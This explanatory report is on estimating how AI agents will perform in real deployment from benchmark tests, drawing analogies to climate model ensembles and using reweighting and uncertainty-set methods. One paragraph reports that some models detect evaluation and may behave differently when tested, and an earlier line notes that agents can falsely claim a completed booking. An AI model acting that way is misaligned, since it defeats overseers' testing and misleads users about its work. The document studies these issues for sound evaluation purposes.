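# Constructing credible distributions over deployment environments for testing AI agents

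## Agents, test environments and climate model ensembles

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools or operating software or machines. Before a company deploys an agent, evaluators test it in artificial settings, typically a few dozen or a few hundred, and count how often it succeeds. The agent then works in a great many real settings. The artificial settings only approximate these, so evaluators need to know how far success in tests supports claims about real use. Climate scientists have debated a similar question for decades. They use dozens of computer models, all flawed and many related, to draw conclusions about the one real climate.

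### An office agent and its tests

*AI agents that matter* points out that traditional AI used "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. People who build on language models use the word more narrowly, and many treat it as a matter of degree. A system that searches a company's files, reads six documents, writes a seventh and sends it to a colleague is much more of an agent than a chatbot that answers a single question.

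A manager might ask such an office agent to prepare a summary of a client's account for Thursday's meeting. The agent has to find the client's folder, work out which of three near-identical reports is current, take the purchase figures from a spreadsheet, stay out of files it has no permission to open, and save the summary where the manager will look for it. Evaluators turn a request like this into a *task*, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and a grader (a program, another AI model or a person) scores it. Checking the final state of the files and databases matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Evaluators always test the model together with its harness, the software that lets it call tools and feeds back the results.

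The *environment* is everything the agent acts in and on during a task: files, tools, interfaces, people, permissions, faults and, for agents that work from images or sensors, whatever they see or sense. A *test environment* is one that evaluators build or choose to stand in for real ones. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with their test environments and graders, for comparing agents.

Two benchmarks from 2026 closely resemble the office agent's job. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the workspaces of five kinds of employee, such as a logistics manager and a software developer. The workspaces contain 20,476 files, including obsolete drafts. Each of the 388 tasks depends on an average of 4.7 files, which the agent has to find itself. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates 23 whole organisations, in which AI models play staff who delegate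 work, review it and see only what their role allows. Its 406 tasks come from that activity.

The usual headline result is the *pass rate*, the share of tasks that the agent passes. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of passing task $i$ on a single trial, the pass rate over $n$ tasks is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

and a run with one trial per task gives an estimate of it, which papers often label Pass@1. The average hides how steady the agent is. An agent with a 75% chance on some task will pass it three times running only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$).

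Agents' scores and rankings also depend on how a pass is defined. In OfficeTown, Wei and colleagues require an agent to meet every applicable required criterion to pass a task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 74.4% of tasks passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes 50.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 39.4%, but Terra scores higher than Opus, 76.1 to 67.5, when partial credit is given. Tang and colleagues mainly report the share of individual criteria met, which reached nearly 60% for the best combination of model and harness, so that figure is not comparable with OfficeTown's 74.4%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* observes that evaluators often report a single figure of this kind without making clear whether it describes the fixed benchmark or a larger population of similar questions.

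A real office can differ from the test office in any part of the environment:

- Materials: many benchmarks hand the agent a small package of relevant files. Real folders are deeply nested and full of superseded versions, and finding the right file is a good part of the job.
- Tools: Wei and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three execution frameworks, each with its own prompts and tools. Its partial-credit score was 61.9 in one, 48.6 in another and 40.7 in the third.
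- Permissions: an OfficeTown assistant can read shared files only within the rights of the person who delegated the work. At a real firm, somebody may have set those rights far too wide years ago, or so tight that the agent cannot reach a file it needs.
- Users: colleagues ask vaguely. The Tencent WorkBuddy Bench Team (2026), in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, a set of coding, office and security tasks, writes its requests to match, routinely leaving out the target file or the treatment of awkward cases. Other evaluators have a second language model play the user, and it may be more patient than a person.
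- Faults: logins expire, and a colleague has the spreadsheet locked. A sandbox (a closed-off copy of a computer system) contains such trouble only if the evaluators put it there or left it there by accident.
- Time: the software of Tang and colleagues restores the workspace after every task, so damage done in one task never turns up in the next. Real offices accumulate. In one OfficeTown firm, 27 starting files gained 470 further outputs over 181 simulated days, though each test attempt still begins from a fixed snapshot.
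- Visual or sensor input: some agents work from screenshots and mouse clicks, as Anthropic describes, so a moved button or a pop-up window can matter a great deal to them. For a robot the equivalent might be glare on a camera.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that study AI testing, excluded agents from its general best-practice document. This was partly because testing agents raises questions about sandbox configuration and harness design that testing single answers does not.

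### Climate models and CMIP

A climate model divides the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land into cells and uses known physical equations to compute, one time step after another, how heat, air and water move between them. Scientists call the more complete models, which may include the carbon cycle, Earth system models. A model can't directly compute anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, so modellers add a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from quantities the model does compute. Cells have shrunk from tens of degrees across to about a quarter of a degree, according to Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. A quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometres at the equator, so a cell can still contain many clouds.

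Climate models differ because each modelling centre makes its own choices. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, list these choices: the shape of the grid, the numerical method for solving the equations, and the parameterisations, of which those for clouds and turbulence are among the least certain. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, note that modellers often pick a parameter value simply because it seems to work. Because no centre can show that its choices are the right ones, there are dozens of models, although many share code.

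The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) makes the results of climate modelling centres comparable. It asks the centres to run the same experiments on their own models, with the same inputs, and to publish the output in a common format that anyone can analyse. By CMIP's own count, its sixth phase comprises 322 experiments, 132 registered models and 24.5 petabytes of data, from 48 institutions in 26 countries. Katzenberger and colleagues counted the models available through CMIP in April 2026 and found fewer, over 84 from at least 43 institutes. The seventh phase is under way, and its organisers expect contributions from more than 30 centres (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, rely heavily on this archive. The archive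 is an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it holds whatever models the centres had to offer.

Climate scientists distinguish three reasons why projections for the year 2100 differ. The first is future emissions of greenhouse gases, which are unknown. CMIP7 handles this with seven emission scenarios, from a rollback of current climate policies to rapid cuts, and Dingley and colleagues stress that none of them is a forecast. The second is the climate's response, which differs between models even under the same scenario. The highest of the new scenarios has lower emissions than its predecessor, yet IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the research consortium behind much scenario work, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C under it because of uncertainty about the climate system. The third is chaos, meaning that a tiny change in the starting weather produces a different sequence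 of warm and cold years, even with the same model and scenario. This variation can be badly misleading when there are few runs. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study in which sets of two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, when the known response is cooling.

A common way to measure the three, which Hawkins and Sutton proposed in 2009, starts by fitting a smooth curve to each model's output over time. The variance between the models' curves stands for model uncertainty, the leftover wobble around the curves for chaotic variability, and the variance between the averages for different scenarios for scenario uncertainty. The total is then a sum:

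$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{scenario}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{variability}}$$

The method assumes that a smooth curve captures the response to emissions and that the parts add up to the total. Later researchers relaxed the first assumption by running each model many times and averaging the runs instead of fitting a curve.

Climate scientists use different kinds of ensemble, or collections of models or runs whose results they interpret together, to study different sources of uncertainty. A multi-model ensemble combines structurally different models, usually from different centres. A perturbed-parameter ensemble runs one model many times with different values for chosen parameters. An initial-condition ensemble runs one model many times from slightly different starting states. Scenario uncertainty needs no special kind of ensemble, because scientists can run the same models under several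 scenarios. Tebaldi and Knutti argue that varying the parameters of one model, however widely, can hardly capture what a different structure would do. Similarly, an evaluator who adds or removes clutter in one simulated file store presumably learns little about a firm that keeps everything in email.

### One Earth, many offices

The agent has no counterpart in climate modelling, because a climate model produces a result on its own, while a test environment produces one only with an agent in it.

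| Climate science | Agent testing |
|---|---|
| Climate model | Test environment |
| Observations of the climate | Deployment records, such as logs and outcomes from real use |
| Projection of the future climate | Predicted performance in use |
| Emission scenario | Assumption about who will use the agent, and for what |
| Runs from different starting states | Repeated trials of one task |

The comparison fails in one respect, because there is only one Earth but there are many deployment environments. If one climate model projects three degrees of warming under some scenario and another projects five, they cannot both be right, and any disagreement beyond what chaos explains is a sign of ignorance. The spread between models does not show all of that ignorance, because errors common to every model do not appear in it. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) build this point into their statistics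 in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's pass rates in OfficeTown, 56.3% on design work and 92.9% on clinical work, can both be right, because design offices and clinics both exist and the agent may simply do worse in one than in the other. Even the ranking of agents can change with the work. For example, xAI's Grok-4.7 trails Astra overall but beats it on assurance tasks, 70.2% to 63.8%. Some of the spread across test environments is therefore real variety, which better research would describe more accurately but not remove.

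On top of the variety comes ignorance of how it is distributed. Suppose a maker of medical devices gives Astra a mixture of design and clinical tasks, and suppose, generously, that OfficeTown's rates carry over to the firm. If nine tasks in ten are design work, the firm should expect a pass rate of

$$0.9 \times 56.3\% + 0.1 \times 92.9\% \approx 60\%$$

and if the proportions are the other way round, about 89%. The agent is the same in both cases. OfficeTown's overall 74.4% has a mixture inside it as well. The published rates fit a benchmark with 103 design tasks and 28 clinical ones, and counting all eight of its domains equally would lift the result to 79%. Wei and colleagues chose those domains for their economic relevance and because people can do the work on a computer, which is a sensible way to choose and tells a firm nothing about its own proportions.

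Climate varies by place and season, but climate scientists know how that variety is distributed. To average temperature over the globe, they weight each cell by its area, and nobody disputes the areas. Agent evaluators don't have comparable knowledge of deployment environments. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* goes some way towards this by matching its mix of tasks to categories from an internal analysis of real usage, but it presents its task groups as a description of what the benchmark covers, not as an estimate of production traffic. Evaluators do have the advantage of being able to observe more than one environment. Observations give climate scientists only a single realisation of the Earth system, as Sansom and colleagues note, while an evaluator who doubts a result can examine another office, often within weeks of a release.

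Knowing the proportions would still leave uncertainty about the rates, which come from simulations. Wei and colleagues leave it to future research to check their simulated work against real professional practice. Even if a device maker knew its exact mix of tasks, the figure of 56.3% would still be based only on simulated design offices.

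## The deployment distribution and what is known about it

A medical device maker could expect GPT-6 Astra to pass 60% or 89% of its tasks, depending on the mix of design and clinical work. To know which, it needs the *deployment distribution*, which is how often each kind of environment and task occurs in real use of the agent, over a stated period and user population. For example, "requests from the 400 staff of one firm between January and June" specifies the period and the population. Nobody could check a claim about "real-world office work" because that description leaves out both.

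### Performance in use

Let $s$ stand for a situation, meaning a task together with its environment, and $m(a,s)$ for the score that agent $a$ can expect there, such as its chance of passing. Performance in use is the expected score over the deployment distribution:

$$T(a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_{\text{deploy}}}[m(a,s)]=\sum_s P_{\text{deploy}}(s)\,m(a,s)$$

A benchmark's pass rate is the same kind of average with different frequencies, $P_{\text{test}}$, which depend on how many tasks of each kind the evaluators included. Evaluators who know both sets of frequencies can correct for the difference by weighting each test result:

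$$T(a)=\sum_s P_{\text{test}}(s)\,\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s)}{P_{\text{test}}(s)}\,m(a,s)$$

$P_{\text{test}}$ cancels, so this is the same $T(a)$ as before, but now it is an average over test results. Pollsters do the same when their sample contains too many pensioners. Suppose evaluators give the office agent 100 tasks, and the firm's records show a different mix:

| Kind of task | Tests | Passed | Share of real use | Weight |
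|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 60 | 48 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 30 | 18 | 30% | 1 |
| Scheduling | 10 | 3 | 40% | 4 |

The plain pass rate is 69%. The reweighted one is $0.3 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 54\%$.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise here, because only ten scheduling tests now account for 40% of the result. Three passes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and this uncertainty alone would put $T(a)$ between 45% and 68%. The method also assumes that test tasks of each kind are about as hard as real ones. If the firm's spreadsheets are messier than the test spreadsheets, the measured pass rate will be wrong for the firm's work, and reweighting will not correct it.

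Reweighting fails where the tests have no cases. Suppose staff start sending the agent scanned handwritten forms, which soon make up 10% of requests, and no test contains one. $P_{\text{test}}$ is zero for the forms, so the weight is undefined and there is no result to apply it to. Statisticians call this missing support. Adding up the weighted results gives 49%, which amounts to assuming that the agent fails every form. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 54% again, but only by assuming that the agent handles forms as well as it handles everything else. The true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 59%, and the existing tests can't narrow that range.

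Missing support is probably normal for agent benchmarks. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on its chat site Claude.ai in late 2025, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sample. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder. A benchmark the size of OfficeTown, which has 406 tasks, could include at most about one in seven of 3,000 kinds of task. Evaluators can group related tasks to fill the gaps, but then they must assume that the agent does as well on the untested tasks in a group as on the tested ones.

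*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, $s$ should include whether the situation looks like a test. Tests that the agent recognises then provide no results for situations that look real, and adding more tasks would not close this gap.

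### A fixed benchmark and the tasks behind it

NIST calls performance on the exact questions in a benchmark *benchmark accuracy*, and performance across the broader universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. The estimates may be nearly identical, but the uncertainty differs. With $n$ tasks and $k$ trials of each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for the broader universe, is roughly

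$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nk}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ how much its results vary over repeated trials of one task. For a claim about the fixed benchmark only the second term matters, and more trials can make it as small as anyone likes. For the broader universe the first term remains however often evaluators repeat the same tasks.

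NIST compared benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy using results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, an evaluator could be confident which model did better on the benchmark's questions, but not which would do better on new ones. NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

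They also separate variance between questions from variance between attempts at the same question, which helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or attempts. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, so adding questions would help most there. Results on the logic problems varied more between attempts at the same question, so more attempts would help most.

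Generalized accuracy is still not $T(a)$. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of OfficeTown's 406 tasks. If each task counts as one independent pass or fail, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 79%. The device maker's expected rates, 60% and 89%, are both outside that interval. This is consistent because the interval covers only the chance variation from drawing these 406 tasks instead of others the same designers might have written in the same proportions. It doesn't account for the difference between their proportions and the device maker's.

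### What to count

The success rate also depends on whether it is averaged over tasks or over users. Suppose nine people in an office each send the agent one task a week, and it succeeds 60% of the time. A tenth person sends 91 tasks a week, and it succeeds on 90% of them. The success rate is 87% averaged over tasks but 63% averaged over users. A firm that wants to know how much work the agent will get done needs the per-task figure, while a manager deciding whether to give the agent to everyone may care more about the per-user figure.

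Counting actions gives yet another distribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. But a coding job with fifty file edits enters such a sample about fifty times as often as a job that needs one call, so the study over-represents long workflows, as Anthropic acknowledges. Software's share of tasks is presumably lower, but Anthropic can't calculate it because it can't reliably link the calls of a customer's agent into sessions. The success rate for actions also differs from the success rate for tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its actions right will finish only about 61% of fifty-action tasks without an error ($0.99^{50}$).

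To measure expected harm, evaluators replace the score $m(a,s)$ with the size of the damage, which makes the average depend heavily on a few situations. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, but these roughly 8,000 calls may well contribute more to expected harm than the other 990,000 combined.

### What usage data show

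AI companies hold the largest records of how people use agents, and several published summaries in 2025 and 2026. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, took a different route and collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to files, websites and other software. Stein also compared the share of computer and mathematical work across studies:

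| What the study counted | Period | Computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| Use of ChatGPT | May 2024 to June 2025 | 36.6% |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | November 2025 | 36.0% |
| Use of Claude through the programming interface | November 2025 | 51.7% |
| Volume of text through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many firms' models | May to November 2025 | 58.0% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July to October 2025 | 30.4% |
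| Users of Comet | July to October 2025 | 28.8% |
| Published agent tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 65.8% |
| Downloads of those tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 92.0% |

An evaluator could use this table to defend any figure from 29% to 92% for the share of technical work. Some of the spread is real, since these products attract different people, and some comes from the unit being counted, as the last two rows show. Downloads probably exaggerate the share of programmers. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers (the packages that contain the tools) to download records, and those records count installations, not uses. They also miss the connectors that an office worker switches on inside a chatbot. Stein warns that the figures might mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The share of IT tools is 80% in records from Smithery, a registry that also counts uses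 of remotely hosted tools, compared with 90% in the downloads.

The trend in Stein's data is perhaps more useful than the levels. Tools that edit files, send messages or otherwise change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A test suite made up mostly of lookup tasks would have fitted the earlier mix much better than the later one.

The use of individual products is also changing quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Together, these two increases imply that at least 17% of the mix moved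 from one kind of work to another in seven months.

This shift affects $T(a)$ only to the extent that the agent succeeds more often at some kinds of work than at others. If its success rates on the easiest and hardest kinds were 40 points apart, moving 17% of the mix could change the overall rate by at most 7 points. Changes within a kind of work may matter more. Anthropic estimated from prices on freelance job sites that the average session's value rose by 27% over the period, which suggests that people were giving the agent more demanding work.

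OpenAI's agent Codex started with software developers and is spreading beyond them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, so at least four-fifths of the users at the end of that period were not active at its start. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers make up about 20% of more than five million weekly users, and that their number is growing over three times as fast as that of developers.

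Trends in one product can also mislead. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Part of this drop is probably due to people moving to agents, so it doesn't show that they gave up coding with AI. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT within OpenAI.

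Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, notes that every metric in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI itself. Privacy rules also limit what the companies' own researchers can see. Anthropic has Claude classify the records because its staff can't inspect the underlying data, and its system drops any cluster of activity with too few calls or customers. Dropping these clusters protects customers but removes the unusual uses that test suites are most likely to lack. The study of Claude Code sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and has no data on whether anyone went on to use the code. In the records of tool calls, several of the riskiest clusters appear to be other people's security evaluations.

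### Whether anyone can assume a distribution

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that for open-ended use of language models, evaluators can't simply assume a deployment distribution. Their argument has three premises:

1. What a system meets next depends on users' choices, on its own responses, on the interface and on the surrounding workflow.
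2. The history of past conversations can't by itself identify the process that will produce future inputs.
3. Specifying a probability distribution does not establish that future interactions will follow it.

They conclude that unless someone can justify the assumptions connecting the tests to future use, benchmark averages have no defensible interpretation as guarantees.

There is good evidence that users respond to the agent. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Some of this may be selection, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session. But if users adapt even partly, the distribution depends on the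 agent:

$$T(a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_a}[m(a,s)]$$

An agent's overall success rate can fall when the agent improves, because users may trust it with harder work. Suppose an agent passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks users give it are easy. Its overall rate is 82%. Its successor passes 95% and 60%, so users trust it more and make 60% of the work hard. The overall rate falls to 74%. Evaluators could not have predicted this drop from records of the old agent's use. Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts, list capturing such feedback loops among the unsolved problems of monitoring deployed AI.

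The dependence makes $P_a$ harder to estimate, but $P_a$ still exists. Emissions likewise depend on how people respond to warming, and climate researchers handle this by using scenarios. Evaluators can do the same by reporting the pass rate they expect if users keep assigning the present mix of work, and another for a harder mix.

The interface also affects the distribution. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared similar requests for blog posts and articles across its products. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users also left more to the agent when the underlying model was the same. A redesign could therefore change the distribution abruptly. A firm that controls its own software can treat the date of a redesign as the start of a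 new distribution, but a firm whose supplier updates the product without notice can't do this.

Every forecast from data relies on a premise like the one about past conversations, so what matters is how quickly old records stop being representative. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to measure this for chatbots with a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They divided the requests by time, by user group (early or late adopters, light or heavy users) and by location. They then paired the parts to create 192 settings, in each of which a model trains on one part and answers requests from another.

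Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models on each of 27 training sets, making 81 models. In each setting, they compared one of these models with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on requests from the part of the data that supplied the test. Both answered 100 requests per setting, 57,600 across the three base models, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They measured how similar two sets of requests were with several scores, including MAUVE, which is close to 1 for sets with the same make-up. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

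| Training and test requests differ in | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. A losing answer may still be usable. As expected, when the gap between training and test months widened, the requests became less alike and the models lost more often.

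Of the three comparisons, requests differed least between user groups, yet the models lost to the oracle about twice as often there as in the comparisons over time. The study's design probably explains part of this. In the comparisons over time, the oracle's training data came from all months up to the test, including those available to its opponent, so the two models had more in common. Heavy users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle trained on their requests may have seen near-copies of the test. LENS is good evidence that requests change within a year and differ between groups of users, but much weaker evidence about agents, because it tested small models on opening messages, without tools. A more capable system may cope far better with unfamiliar requests.

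The remaining premise, that specifying a distribution doesn't make it true, is hard to dispute. It also applies to generalized accuracy, which refers to a population of "similar questions" that nobody has sampled. Support for a distribution comes from how it was obtained. For instance, an evaluator could draw requests at random from the complete log of a defined workflow and check that later months look the same.

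Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible distribution, and they want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. For example, an insurer's agent might read claims from one fixed form and either approve them or pass them to a person. Customers can't give it harder kinds of work as they come to trust it, and the form changes only when the insurer changes it. The work still varies in regular ways, but a long enough record includes that variation. On Claude.ai and its sister products, tax-related requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A week of logs from May would badly understate these requests, a problem that a full year of logs would avoid.

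An agent that anyone can use for anything has no such boundaries. The usage data rule out many possible deployment distributions for it but leave more than one, and evaluators can work with those that remain.

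## Sets of plausible distributions

When the evidence fits many deployment distributions, evaluators can report what the agent would achieve under all of them. An *uncertainty set*, written $\mathcal{U}$, contains every deployment distribution that the evidence does not rule out. Each distribution $Q$ in the set gives the agent an expected score $T_Q(a)$, and evaluators report the lowest and the highest:

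$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} T_Q(a)\;\le\; T(a)\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} T_Q(a)$$

The true score lies between these limits if the true distribution is in the set and the pass rates from the tests hold in real use. The middle of the range is no more likely than its ends, because nobody has assigned any probabilities.

### Ranges on the shares of named classes

Suppose a supplier wants to sell an office agent to small firms. Its evaluators sort requests by where the firm keeps its files, test the agent in each kind of office, and use a few customers' records to bound how common each kind is.

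| Where the files are | Pass rate | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy shared folders | 80% | 20–50% |
| Cluttered shared folders | 65% | 30–60% |
| Email attachments | 30% | 5–30% |

The shares have to add up to 100%, so they can't all sit at their lower limits (which add up to 55%) or at their upper ones (140%). To find the lowest possible pass rate, give the email offices as much of the work as their range allows, 30%. Tidy folders then get their minimum of 20%, and cluttered folders get the remaining 50%, which is within their range:

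$$0.2\times 80\% + 0.5\times 65\% + 0.3\times 30\% = 57.5\%$$

For the highest, tidy folders get their maximum of 50%, email its minimum of 5%, and cluttered folders the remaining 45%:

$$0.5\times 80\% + 0.45\times 65\% + 0.05\times 30\% = 70.75\%$$

With hundreds of classes, the same problem is a linear programme that a computer solves in moments. The calculation treats the pass rates as exact. If each might be five points too high or too low, the range would grow by five points at each end.

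This construction is useful because each limit applies to a named class, so a buyer who thinks 30% is too low a ceiling for email can raise it and redo the calculation. But it only represents changes *between* classes, so, like reweighting, it can't correct for real cluttered folders that are worse than the ones in the tests. Splitting the class more finely would help, but each new class would need its own limits and tests.

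### Work that fits no class

Now suppose 5% of requests come from firms that fit none of the three descriptions, perhaps because they photograph paper files with a phone. The ranges in the table describe the other 95%. Like the handwritten forms earlier, photographed paper has no test results, so the pass rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%:

$$0.95\times 57.5\% + 0.05\times 0\% \approx 54.6\%$$
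$$0.95\times 70.75\% + 0.05\times 100\% \approx 72.2\%$$

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the general version of this calculation for missing data. Split the chance of success into a tested and an untested part:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{pass}\mid\text{tested})\,P(\text{tested}) + P(\text{pass}\mid\text{untested})\,P(\text{untested})$$

Records and tests can supply every term on the right-hand side except $P(\text{pass}\mid\text{untested})$, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If the mix of tested work were known exactly, the range for $P(\text{pass})$ would be as wide as the untested share. Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than its logical range but larger than a single point. Collecting more of the same data reduces sampling error, but narrowing this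 set requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

One such assumption is that the untested cases resemble the tested ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". It would remove the widening altogether, but Manski considers it rarely credible outside a well-run randomised experiment. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The evaluators might make a weaker assumption, for instance that the agent does no better on photographed paper than in tidy folders. That caps the unknown rate at 80% and lowers the upper limit from 72.2% to 71.2%. The gain is small, but hardly anyone would object to the assumption.

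Combining sources can narrow a range further. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. In the office example, suppose a survey of firms puts the email share at 15–40%, while the records gave 5–30%. Together they leave 15–30%, and the agent's best case over the three listed classes falls from 70.75% to 67.25%. Ranges can be intersected this way only if both sources measure the same share. A survey that counts firms and a log that counts requests measure different shares, so intersecting their ranges would produce a narrow range that is wrong.

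### Distances from a reference distribution

Evaluators sometimes have a decent estimate of the whole mix but no idea which classes will grow. They can then use the estimate as a reference distribution $P$ and include in the set every distribution within a stated distance of it. There are two common ways to measure the distance.

An *f-divergence* compares the share of each situation under the new distribution with its share under the reference. It feeds the ratio of the two into a function $f$ and averages the results:

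$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_s P(s)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\right),\qquad \mathcal{U}=\{Q: D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\}$$

The function $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The usual choice, $f(t)=t\ln t$, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The set is often called a ball, and $\rho$ is its radius.

A reference distribution of 35% tidy, 45% cluttered and 20% email gives a pass rate of 63.25%. The worst distribution within a KL radius of 0.1 comes from multiplying each reference share by $e^{-\lambda m(a,s)}$, where $m(a,s)$ is the agent's pass rate in that class and $\lambda$ is as large as the radius allows, and then rescaling the shares to sum to one. This shifts weight toward classes where the agent does worse, giving about 22% tidy, 39% cluttered and 39% email, with a pass rate of 54.8%. The best distribution within the same radius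 gives about 71%.

The lower limit is below the 57.5% found earlier because the KL ball doesn't take into account the evidence that email makes up at most 30% of requests. Evaluators could add this 30% cap as a further condition. A KL ball also excludes any situation with a share of zero in the reference, such as photographed paper, however large the radius, because any distribution that includes such a situation is infinitely far from the reference.

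The *Wasserstein distance* does not have this problem. It measures how much work has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{s,s'}\gamma(s,s')\,d(s,s')$$

Here $\gamma(s,s')$ is the amount of probability moved from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two, and the minimum is over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. Distributions in the set can include a situation missing from the reference if it is close to one that is there. If the pass rate changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, moving from the reference to any distribution within radius $r$ lowers the agent's pass rate by at most $Lr$ points.

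The worst-case pass rate then depends on the choice of $d$. Suppose that evaluators place tidy and cluttered folders one unit apart, cluttered folders and email two units apart, and tidy folders and email three units apart. With a radius of 0.2, the most damaging plan moves 10% of all requests from cluttered folders to email, and the pass rate drops from 63.25% to 59.75%. If the evaluators had placed email only one unit from cluttered folders, the same radius would have allowed a move of 20%, and the pass rate would have dropped to 56.25%. For an agent that works from screenshots, some distances have an obvious measure, such as how many pixels a button has moved. It's much harder to say how far an office with strict permissions is from one with lax permissions.

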